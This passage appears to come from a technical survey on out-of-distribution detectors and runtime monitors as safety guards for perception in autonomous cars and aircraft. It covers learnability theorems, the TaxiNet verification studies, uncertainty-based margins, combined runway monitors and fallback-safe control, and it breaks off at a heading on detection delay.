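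Koutsoukos acknowledges that the p-values may be neither independent nor uniform, and assumes that frames within a short window differ mainly by random noise. That would make the frames exchangeable with one another, but the bound also requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration frames. Engineers can meet this requirement for single frames by calibrating on one random frame from each of 999 separate journeys. The 1% limit then applies to a random frame from a new journey of the same kind, though false alarms may still come in long bursts.

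Conditions can also change after calibration. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) calibrated detectors on training data to reject at most 10% of ID inputs, but they rejected 19.4% of ID test inputs on average.

Recalibrating on the inputs that arrive in use can restore the limit, but those inputs have no ID or OOD labels. Balachandran proved that the missing labels restrict how many OOD inputs a guard can catch. Suppose that 5% of the inputs are OOD and that they look exactly like the most novel tenth of the ID inputs. That tenth makes up 9.5% of all inputs, so 14.5% of them look novel. Harmless drift in the ID data could produce the same stream with no OOD inputs, and in that case the guard may reject only 10%. Because the inputs look the same in both cases, the guard must keep to 10% in both, and it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the OOD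 inputs.

### Why ID data cannot limit misses

Any guard that accepts 99% of ID inputs has a 100% miss rate on some OOD distribution. If an OOD distribution produces only inputs that the guard accepts, such as the same accepted image every time, the guard misses all of them. This proof works for every scoring method and any amount of ID data.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a related result that holds at every threshold, even for a guard that uses the exact ID distribution. A score reduces an image to one number, so two different distributions of images can have the same distribution of scores. Suppose a guard measures only the distance from the average cyclist, and cyclists lie around this average in all directions. The guard has an AUROC of 0.5 on a new class whose members lie at the same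 distances but all in one direction.

These proofs allow OOD distributions that nobody would want to detect. For example, one that produces only ordinary photographs of cyclists differs from the training distribution, but the guard should accept those photographs. The argument therefore matters for safety only if A also contains dangerous novelties. ID data can't rule this out, because a guard that accepts 99% of new ID images must accept many images that nobody has examined. Tests have found real cases, such as the donuts that a detector accepted as familiar. Certificates against small perturbations avoid the problem only because somebody supplies the unfamiliar image that each one covers.

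### When detection is learnable

If the unknown can be anything, then no guard is safe from it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, asked which restrictions on the unknown make detection possible. They call an ID distribution mixed with an OOD distribution a domain, and the set of domains that might occur a domain space. An algorithm A receives a sample S of n labelled ID examples and chooses a rule h from a fixed set H. The risk R_D(h) is the rule's average loss in domain D, from misclassifying ID inputs and from accepting OOD ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

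E[ R_D(A(S)) ] − inf_h R_D(h) ≤ ε(n)

for every domain D in the space, where ε(n) approaches 0 as n grows. In other words, with enough ID data the algorithm does almost as well as the best rule in H, whichever domain turns out to be the real one. Fang and colleagues also give a version for AUROC, with broadly similar results.

Learning can fail if the ID and OOD distributions overlap, meaning that some inputs can come from either. Suppose distant silhouettes make up 10% of ID images and 20% of OOD images, and all other images are easy to separate. The error rates then depend on how common OOD images are.

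| Share of images that are OOD | Errors if the guard accepts silhouettes | Errors if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |

The better choice differs between the two rows, and no amount of ID data shows which row applies. Fang and colleagues prove that if every domain is possible, detection is not learnable for any H that can divide inputs into accepted and rejected in at least two ways.

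Their second impossibility theorem shows that OOD detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap. It applies when the set of rules, H, has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of inputs that the rules can divide in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension, and in ordinary classification this guarantees learnability. OOD detection is still impossible to learn if H can reject any given input and there is no limit on how many inputs its rules can accept.

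The same paper proves that learning is possible in several cases:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** A large enough network can learn if the distributions don't overlap. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size. A guard could accept only the exact images it had already seen, and it would need an impossible amount of data.
- **Finitely many possible ID distributions.** For each of them, H must contain one rule that is close to the best both on its ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.
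- **OOD inputs that are spread out.** The OOD distribution can't concentrate in a tiny region, and H must contain a rule that makes no errors.
- **A minimum distance.** Every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every ID input, within a bounded space. Nearest-neighbour detectors then succeed with enough data.

Fang and colleagues leave a theory of near-OOD detection as an open question, and note that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap.

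### Uniform and non-uniform learning

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two meanings of "enough data". Detection is uniformly learnable if engineers can fix in advance a number of in-distribution examples that is enough for every domain in the space. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always eventually stops with a good rule, but no single limit on the number of examples it needs holds for all domains.

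They proved that assuming no overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, even in the weaker sense. If a share α of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every domain. When α is 10%, this bound is 9%, while a guard that accepts every input has an error of 10%.

Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that arbitrarily large groups of inputs can be divided into ID and OOD in every possible way, and that each distribution can place its probability anywhere within its own region. Under these assumptions, no fixed number of examples is enough. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 such inputs are ID and the algorithm has seen 100 examples. At least 400 ID inputs remain unseen, and nothing in the examples distinguishes them from the 500 OOD inputs.

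The table gives the assumptions under which Garov and Chaudhuri studied learning, all in addition to a lack of overlap.

| Further assumption | What the guard accepts | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | No |
| OOD inputs are more than τ from ID inputs | Everything within τ of a training example | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
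| OOD density changes gradually | Everything within a small radius of a training example | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| ID density changes gradually | Regions with a high estimated ID density | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| ID region is convex, with a continuous distribution | Everything between training examples | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

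The minimum distance gives the clearest guarantee. A guard that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example never accepts an OOD input, even with little data. Adding examples only reduces its false alarms, but it may need a huge number of them. Covering a ball of radius 5τ takes at least 25 balls of radius τ in two dimensions, and at least about 10⁷⁰ in 100 dimensions. Fewer are enough if the ID inputs occupy only a small part of that space.

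These assumptions can also be false for the features of a real network. A convex region contains every point between any two of its members. In the earlier example, with cyclists at −3, pedestrians at 3 and horses at 0, the horses lie between the two known classes, so the guard would accept them.

### Assuming the shape of the ID region

Engineers could instead assume that the ID region belongs to a known family of shapes, such as boxes. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that deciding whether an input is ID or OOD then amounts to learning a region from examples inside it. A long-established method accepts an input only if it lies in every region of the family that contains all the training examples. This method works for any distribution of inputs if the finite intersections of the family's regions have a finite VC dimension.

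For boxes, the method accepts any input inside the smallest box around the training examples, much as the monitor of Henzinger and colleagues does for each cluster. If the ID region is a box, the smallest box lies inside it and so contains no OOD inputs. With two features, 1,753 examples are enough to keep false alarms below 1% with 95% confidence. But the horse at (0.5, 0.1) was inside the cyclists' box, so the ID region for cyclists is not a box and the guarantee does not apply.

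The problem becomes much harder if the accepted region must itself belong to the assumed family. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) constructed a family for which the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether a deterministic learner exists. The result requires an input space far larger than the set of all digital images, and a guard's accepted region doesn't have to belong to the family anyway.

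### Assumptions from physics and the operating conditions

Detection, the third premise, can therefore be proved only under an assumption about what unknown inputs look like. Engineers can reply that they often have such an assumption. They don't know which objects will appear on a road, but they know that a solid object takes up space.

Suppose that the road surface stays within 5 cm of a flat plane, that every obstacle that matters rises at least 20 cm above that plane, and that a lidar measures height above the plane to within 5 cm. The lidar then reads at most 10 cm for the road and at least 15 cm for an obstacle, so a guard with a threshold of 12 cm detects every such obstacle without a false alarm, including kinds that nobody anticipated. Like the theorems, this guarantee assumes a minimum separation, but the separation is in physical height, which engineers can measure, rather than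 between learned features.

The assumption can still fail if the lidar gets no reflection from a dark surface or the road rises steeply ahead. Engineers can test the sensor on dark materials and exclude steep roads from the ODD. They have no similar way to test whether all unknown objects have unusual features, because a detector fitted to some outliers can fail on others.

The ODD can also limit which objects are likely to appear, but this doesn't make unknown ones easy to detect. Koutsoukos tested a detector on airport images of airplanes, ground vehicles and people, with people as the unknown class. Even in this narrow setting, its AUROC was only about 0.85.

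A proof based on height also covers only hazards that have height, so it would not show that the guard detects a flooded road or a missing manhole cover.

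## Connecting the detector to a safety proof

To connect a guard to a safety proof, engineers have to work out how often perception goes wrong on the images the guard accepts, and what the vehicle then does. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway.

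### A table in place of the camera

The system's network, TaxiNet, uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. The controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

Nobody can model the camera, the weather and a 24-layer network exactly, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced all three with a table of error probabilities. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 images, and counted how often it output each band for each true band. In 7,035 of the images, for example, the aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead. The network classified 67.5% of these correctly, 30.4% as pointing left and 2.1% as pointing right.

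The table, the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end off the taxiway.

The shortest of these paths take three steps, and their probability follows from the published table. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead.

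1. Wrong estimates make the controller turn right, with probability 0.266. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right.
2. The controller should turn left, but with probability 0.199 it goes straight. The aircraft moves into the outermost band on the right.
3. The controller goes straight again, with probability 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying the three gives 0.0091, and the matching path on the left adds less than 0.0001, so the chance is about 0.9%. The model is too coarse for this figure to be the risk to a real aircraft. But the method does change the argument, which no longer needs a fixed limit on perception error and now concludes with a probability of staying safe.

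### What the guard changes

The guard in this system checks for signs of model error rather than novelty, so it targets the model scope. Păsăreanu and colleagues used another 5,554 labelled images to find patterns of neuron values that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern matched 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. The guard rejects any image that matches one of the selected patterns. Păsăreanu and colleagues had no access to TaxiNet's training data, which ruled out many standard checks.

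The last row of the table repeats the three-step calculation with the probabilities for accepted images.

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 100% | 82.1% |
| Position band correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading band correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Average position error | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.9° | 6.4° |
| Chance of leaving the taxiway in three steps | 0.9% | 0.4% |

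The network had put the heading in the wrong band for 58% of the 1,983 images the guard rejected, compared with 30% of all images. The guard caught only about a third of the heading errors, but the chance of leaving the taxiway fell by more than half. The aircraft leaves the taxiway only after several mistakes in a row, so a small improvement at each step multiplies.

### Ten failed checks in a row

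When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. In the model, each image passes with probability 0.821, regardless of earlier results, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues give a figure on the order of one in a million for a short run.

When fog lasts, ten images taken in quick succession all show it. If one run in 1,000 takes place in fog that the guard always rejects, the chance of aborting is at least 1 in 1,000, about 30,000 times the calculated figure. In the model, the aircraft also stays still while the system takes new images. A real aircraft moving at 5 metres per second and taking ten images a second would travel about 5 metres before it aborted.

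Dependence between mistakes is more dangerous among the images that the guard accepts. The three-step calculation treats these mistakes as independent. If the glare that causes the first mistake also makes each of the next two 50% likely, the chance of leaving the taxiway with the guard in place rises from 0.4% to about 6%.

The table has sampling error too. The network never reported a position right of centre for any of the 398 images taken from the far left of the taxiway, but a true rate of this error of up to 0.75% is consistent with that result at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, but only for very short runs, and they had to leave out the kinds of error that never occurred in their data.

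They also state the assumption that matters most for novelty, which is that the images always come from one fixed distribution and that the test set represents it. The table gives no error rate for a taxiway under snow if the test set has no snow. A novelty detector would help by rejecting such images, but its own misses would then have to go into the calculation. Suppose that 1% of images are novel, that the detector accepts 60% of those and 95% of the familiar ones, and that the network is wrong on 1% of familiar images and on all novel ones. The error rate among accepted images is then

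(0.99 × 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.60 × 1) / (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.60) = 1.6%

Engineers can measure the two figures for familiar images, but they can only guess the share of novel images, the detector's miss rate on them, and the network's error rate on the ones the detector misses. Even a correct average would mislead, because the novel images would arrive together when it snowed.

### Separate proofs for bright and dark

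If engineers know which conditions matter, they can build a table for each. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network estimated heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far during two periods of 20 steps each, assuming at least a 90% chance that it started on the line and pointing straight ahead.

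| Lighting in the two periods | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. It treats the lighting as if it were drawn independently at each step. The calculation with ten failed checks made the same mistake about fog.

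Watson and colleagues also prove a limit for conditions that arrive in an unknown order. They look for a set of starting situations with two properties. Whichever condition comes next, the chance of failure during that period is at most ε, and an aircraft that doesn't fail is again in one of those situations at the end. The chance of failure over k periods is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

They could prove this for bright periods alone with ε at 1%, which gives a limit of 9.6% over ten periods. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, they used an ε of 30.6%, and the limit reaches 84% after five periods.

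This method needs a complete list of conditions and a set of images for each. Its list has two conditions. Snow is not one of them, and dusk lies between them. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes to future work.

In such a proof, a detector could establish which table currently applies, or that none does. In a second case study, with a model racing car, Watson and colleagues assume that the controller always has correct information about which kind of track segment the car is on. A real detector would sometimes mistake dark conditions for bright ones, so the proof would also need a table of those errors.

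### Monitoring the estimates instead of the images

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* uses the same taxiing system but makes no assumption about the images. A program works backwards from the unsafe states through the model of the controller and the aircraft, and rules out only the network's estimates that lead to an unsafe state. The result is the weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe, meaning that a network is safe exactly when it meets the assumption.

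Many wrong estimates are harmless. If the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right, the network may report that it is on the line and pointing right, or that it is to the right and pointing straight ahead. The controller correctly turns left in either case. A single limit on the error in metres or degrees would needlessly rule out some of these estimates.

A guard can't check an estimate against the true position, which is unknown while the system is running. The program therefore also derives a stricter assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. Suppose the aircraft starts on the line and the first estimate makes the controller turn right. According to the model, the aircraft must now be to the right and pointing right, so the guard accepts only estimates that lead to a left turn and aborts on any other. Such guards stay small, with 301 states for 101 position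 bands and three headings.

If the motion model is right, this guard keeps the aircraft on the taxiway whatever the camera shows, including snow or an unanticipated object, so the argument no longer depends on the Generalisation or Detection premises. But the guard estimates the aircraft's position by dead reckoning, using a known starting point and the commands given since. A crosswind or a slippery surface would make that estimate wrong, and an aircraft that moved exactly as modelled could follow the line without a camera.

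The guard also aborts often. With the error probabilities in the paper's model, it would abort on the second image in about 8% of runs. The chance of aborting approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The safety proof then depends almost entirely on the Fallback premise.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general form for such arguments. A guarantee needs a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the model. Since the proof depends on the accuracy of the world model, a run-time check can also compare the model's predictions with sensor readings. On the taxiway, a mismatch could mean that the network has misread an image or that the wind has moved the aircraft. The guard can't distinguish between these causes,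 but either is a reason to stop relying on the proof.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

The perception contracts of Miao and colleagues give a set of permitted estimates for each true state, and they use them in reverse while the car is driving. From an estimate y, they work out the set M⁻¹(y) of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these were the real one:

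x̂ = the state x in M⁻¹(y) ∩ R with the highest risk J(x)

where R is the region in which the controller can keep the car safe. Suppose perception places the car ahead at 30 metres, and the true distance behind such an estimate can be anything from 22 to 34 metres. The controller behaves as if the distance were 22.

Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if the true state is always in the set and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. They built the sets by training a network on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from a driving simulator, in 20 kinds of weather. On new data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the first condition did not hold. The correction still made most of the unsafe scenarios safe, and those journeys took only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

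Novel objects pose a further difficulty because the set depends only on the estimate, not on the image. If perception places a car and a horse at 30 metres, both lead to the same set, even if the network overestimates distance only for horses. A novelty score could address this by widening the set when the image looks unfamiliar.

### Wider margins for unfamiliar inputs

Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, adjust the safety margin in roughly this way. Their controller has no threshold for accepting or rejecting an input. It computes an uncertainty score u for each input and assumes a larger perception error when the score is higher. For a single quantity such as distance, the margin is

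margin = φ · u, where φ is the largest value of |error| / u on a set of familiar inputs

The car in the braking example needs 18 metres to react and stop at 54 km/h. Suppose φ is 0.5 metres. A cyclist with a score of 2 gets a margin of 1 metre, so the car brakes at a measured gap of 19 metres. Perception places the horse 5 metres too far away. If the horse scores 10, its margin is 5 metres and the car brakes at a measured gap of 23 metres. The true gap is then 18 metres, which is just enough. If the horse looks like a cyclist and scores 2, the car brakes at a measured gap of 19 metres, when the true gap is only 14 metres, and hits the horse.

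An earlier theorem guarantees safety if the true error never exceeds the margin. Yun and Azizan tested their method on a simulated model car that used laser scans to avoid an obstacle. They trained its perception on small circular obstacles, then tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars, running each method 1,000 times. SCOD computes the uncertainty from a single trained network, while a deep ensemble measures how much five networks disagree.

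| | No added margin | Margin from SCOD | Margin from deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| True distance within the margin | – | 20.6% of steps | 70.3% of steps |
| AUROC of the score | – | 0.956 | 0.997 |

The deep ensemble had the better AUROC, but the car using it got stuck in two runs out of three. The margin depends on the size of the scores, which AUROC ignores because it uses only their order. For unfamiliar obstacles, the ensemble's scores were often ten or more times as high as for familiar ones, which made the margin so large that the car had no room left to move. SCOD's scores rose only by a factor of about 2.5. Engineers choosing a detector for this purpose therefore need to know how its score grows with the actual error, which the usual comparisons do not measure.

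Both versions avoided every collision. In a second simulation, with a four-legged robot in fog, the method cut collisions from 97 in 100 trials to none. These are good test results, but they don't prove that the system is safe. With SCOD, the true distance was outside the margin in almost four out of five steps, so the theorem's condition usually failed. The car was safe because most of those errors happened to be harmless.

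A single input with a very low score and a sizeable error would make φ huge, so Yun and Azizan calculated it after discarding inputs whose scores were far from the average, about 15% of the total. When they kept nearly all the inputs, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%. Their choice is understandable but awkward, because an error with a low uncertainty score is the most dangerous kind for this method, and the horse seen from behind would produce one.

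### Predicting danger instead of detecting novelty

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, object to novelty detection as a safety check because an unfamiliar input need not lead to an accident. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the simulated gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many settings, the network kept the pole balanced even though the motion became very unlike the training data, so a novelty detector would have raised a needless alarm.

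They propose monitoring the safety property itself. Their monitor predicts the vehicle's path over the next five steps and calculates

safety value = smallest distance to any obstacle on that path − required distance

The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted safety value is smaller than a margin. For example, if a model car must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls and the monitor predicts that it will come as close as 0.5 metres, the safety value is 0.2 metres, so a margin of 0.25 metres triggers the alarm. The monitor then compares each prediction with what happened. It widens the margin if too many predictions overestimated safety and narrows it if few did.

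This adjustment, called adaptive conformal prediction, gives a guarantee without any assumption about the distribution of inputs. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used, the true safety value falls short of the prediction by more than the margin in at most

10% + 21/T

of T steps, on average. The longest runs of their model car lasted 200 steps, for which the limit is 20.5%, or 41 steps. Those 41 steps could be the ones just before a crash, and the monitor predicts only five steps ahead. A long-run average is a weak form of safety guarantee for a vehicle that can crash only once.

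The monitor also relies on correct perception, which is what a guard on perception is meant to check. Lin and colleagues assume that it receives the map, the vehicle's state and the positions of all obstacles without error. In the tests with the model car, they removed laser readings from the controller's input or added noise to them, but the monitor still received the car's true position. If perception misses the horse, the monitor receives no obstacle there and predicts that a path straight through the horse is safe.

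This kind of monitor could still reduce a novelty detector's false alarms once the vehicle has reliable positions from another source, but it can't establish that those positions are reliable.

### Asking the controller for evidence

Certified control, the architecture that Chow, Richmond and colleagues propose, deals with that problem by requiring the main controller to send a small monitor a certificate before it acts. The certificate is a set of sensor readings that show the action is safe. The controller can use any perception software, and may need a complex network to find this evidence, but the monitor can check it with a short program that engineers can verify formally.

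For example, to be allowed to continue at 54 km/h, the controller might have to give the monitor lidar readings from across the whole lane. The monitor checks that every reading comes from beyond the stopping distance and that the gaps between readings are narrower than the smallest obstacle that matters. A horse within the stopping distance would block some of the beams, so the controller couldn't assemble a valid certificate. This holds whether its network labelled the horse a cyclist or missed it, and regardless of the horse's novelty score.

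The check still depends on assumptions about the sensor and the size of obstacles, much like the proof based on the height of objects above the road, but it handles missing readings differently. If a dark obstacle reflects no laser light, a guard that looks for raised objects accepts the road, while a monitor that requires evidence of a clear lane rejects it because readings from that part of the lane are missing. The same rule would slow the car on a wet, black road that reflects too little light, even with nothing in the way.

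## False alarms, missed inputs and the fallback

False alarms are a nuisance, as when a car slows down on every wet road. The share of a guard's alarms that are false depends largely on how rare novel inputs are.

Suppose a guard checks 10 frames a second, with its threshold set to accept 95% of ID frames. In an hour it checks 36,000 frames and rejects about 1,800 ID frames. If one frame in 10,000 is novel, 3.6 novel frames arrive in that hour. If the guard misses 60% of them, close to what the best detector in one ImageNet comparison missed among near-OOD images, it catches about 1.4 an hour. Counting every rejected ID frame as a false alarm, only about one alarm in 1,250 is real.

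Half of the alarms would be real only if the guard accepted 99.996% of familiar frames without missing more novel ones. Raising the threshold that far would normally make the guard miss many more novel frames.

### Voting over several frames

Engineers can instead have the guard raise an alarm only after several rejections, for example when it rejects at least 6 of the 20 frames in a two-second window. If rejections were independent, the probability of an alarm would be 0.03% for a window of familiar frames and 87% for a window that showed a novel object throughout. The guard would then raise about 0.6 false alarms an hour. At 3.6 novel frames an hour, a novel object would appear for two seconds about once every five and a half hours, and about one alarm in five would be real.

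At the other extreme, the frames in a window are so alike that the guard rejects either all 20 or none, so voting makes no difference. The guard raises 90 false alarms an hour (5% of 1,800 windows) and still misses 60% of the novel objects, and again fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real.

Real video falls between the two. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) measured how long novelty scores stay correlated in simulated driving at 20 frames a second. The correlation fell below 0.1 only for frames more than nine apart, or about half a second. By that measure, a two-second window of 40 frames contains about four nearly uncorrelated scores.

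Some errors last much longer. A horse seen from behind may look like a cyclist for as long as it walks ahead of the car, and low sun can make a familiar road look strange for minutes.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Combining monitors that check different things should help more than checking the same thing repeatedly. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors in series on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

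1. The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within a specified approach cone.
2. The input monitor measures four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges). It rejects the image if any of them is at an extreme of the range in the training data.
3. A box monitor compares the network's features for each runway it reports with those of correct detections in the training data.

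The network was trained on images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. It made an error if it missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. A detection counted as correct only if the reported and true outlines overlapped by at least 70% of the area they covered together.

Dario and colleagues used three measures, each a share of all the images:

- **Safety gain:** images with an error that the monitor rejects.
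- **Residual hazard:** images with an error that the monitor accepts.
- **Availability cost:** images without an error that the monitor rejects.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| ODD and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
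| Input and box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors cut the share of images with an undetected error from 20.2% to 10.5%. But they also unnecessarily rejected 31.1% of all images, almost two-fifths of those the network handled correctly.

The three monitors rejected 40.8% of all images, which accounts for most of the reduction in residual hazard. Rejecting that many at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2%, compared with the 9.7% they achieved. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. The box monitor was the most selective, with a safety gain almost twice what random rejection would have given. The other two did only slightly better than chance at finding errors, though finding errors is not the main purpose of an ODD monitor.

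Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for deployment in safety-critical systems.

### Blur, fog and noise

In a second experiment, they changed the brightness of the same images or added fog, noise or one of two kinds of blur, each at three levels. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes, because the position data stayed the same. The table shows some of the results for the other two monitors.

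| Images | Errors without a monitor | Input monitor: residual hazard | Input monitor: availability cost | Box monitor: residual hazard | Box monitor: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% | 8.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Strong frosted blur | 40.7% | 12.4% | 43.3% | 32.4% | 10.4% |
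| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

The input monitor rejected every image with strong noise, which let no errors through but left the aircraft with no usable images. In medium fog it rejected nearly four images in five, although the network was right about most of them. Dario and colleagues accept such rejection rates, arguing that these conditions are rare.

Under strong noise, the box monitor did worse than random rejection. It rejected 13.2% of the images for a safety gain of 4.7%, while rejecting the same number at random would have gained about 10.8%. This is probably because the monitor checks features only for runways that the network detects, so it has nothing to check when noise hides the runway and the network detects nothing.

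Both monitors failed on images with medium frosted blur. The network's error rate nearly doubled, yet the input monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as without any blur. This blur probably left the four image properties within their usual ranges. With both monitors running, the residual hazard was still 27.5%.

### When stopping is safe

When the guard rejects an image, safety depends on the fallback. An aircraft on a taxiway can brake to a stop, but one about to land has to climb away using instruments that do not depend on the camera. A car can stop almost anywhere, but drivers behind it on a motorway may not expect it to.

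On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless Apollo Go taxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) attributes the halts to safety stops triggered by a suspected system failure. The police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles that had run into the back of stopped taxis. A passenger quoted in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* was stuck for nearly two hours on a ring road while lorries sped past on both sides.

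None of these reports identifies a novelty detector as the cause. But a fleet of cars with the same detector could stop together for a similar reason, for instance if it flagged the first snow of winter as unfamiliar. A fallback that is safe for one car may be unsafe when hundreds use it at once.

### Keeping a fallback within reach

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, do not assume that a safe fallback is always available. Their controller plans ahead so that one remains within reach. They first define a recovery set R, a set of safe states in which the system can remain without its perception network:

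f(x, r(m(x)), w) is in R for every state x in R and every disturbance w

Here m(x) is the set of measurements that remain reliable, such as speed, r is a rule that chooses a command from them, and f gives the next state. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a set, because it can stay there with its motors off. A car parked well away from traffic may also be in one, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is not if the disturbances include other vehicles.

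The controller repeats four steps:

1. Plan a normal manoeuvre from the latest perception estimate, and a fallback manoeuvre that uses only the reliable measurements.
2. Check that the fallback reaches the recovery set within a fixed time and stays safe on the way, whatever the disturbances and whatever the perception error within its limit.
3. Make both plans start with the same command, and carry out that command.
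4. If the guard accepts the next estimate, plan again. If it rejects the estimate, follow the rest of the existing fallback plan.

The shared first command ensures that the fallback plan is still usable when the next image arrives.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road without landing on it. The controller first kept the near side within reach and slowed down. It crossed only once it had found a way to land on the far side if perception failed. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing place only after perception had failed, had to land on the road.

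Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the perception error is within its limit at every step before the alarm. The Fallback premise therefore depends on Detection. If the guard accepts an image in which the horse appears 5 metres too far away, the fallback plan starts from the wrong distance, and the car may no longer have room to brake when the guard rejects the next image.

To limit such misses, they calibrate the guard on complete runs in which perception sometimes fails. The probability that the guard gives no alarm by the time of the first excessive error is at most

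δ + 1/(N + 1) + D

where δ is a limit chosen by the engineers and N is the number of calibration runs with an excessive error. D measures how much the failures in use differ from those in calibration, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With δ at 5% and 39 such runs, the limit is 7.5% if D is 0. Unlike the conformal bounds on false alarms, this one requires examples of failures. If a new kind of failure appears in use, D can be as high as 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

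Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft. Its network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the test runs included rain, snow and darkness. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing, all from the same mix of conditions. With the allowed risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs where the guard triggered the fallback, the aircraft would otherwise have failed. Very few runs ended in a needless stop, even with the allowed risk set at 5%.

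These results are much better than the base-rate example suggests is possible, partly because failures were common in the test and the guard had seen similar ones during calibration. A single false alarm would end the journey, because the method does not allow a return to normal operation after an alarm.

### Detection delay

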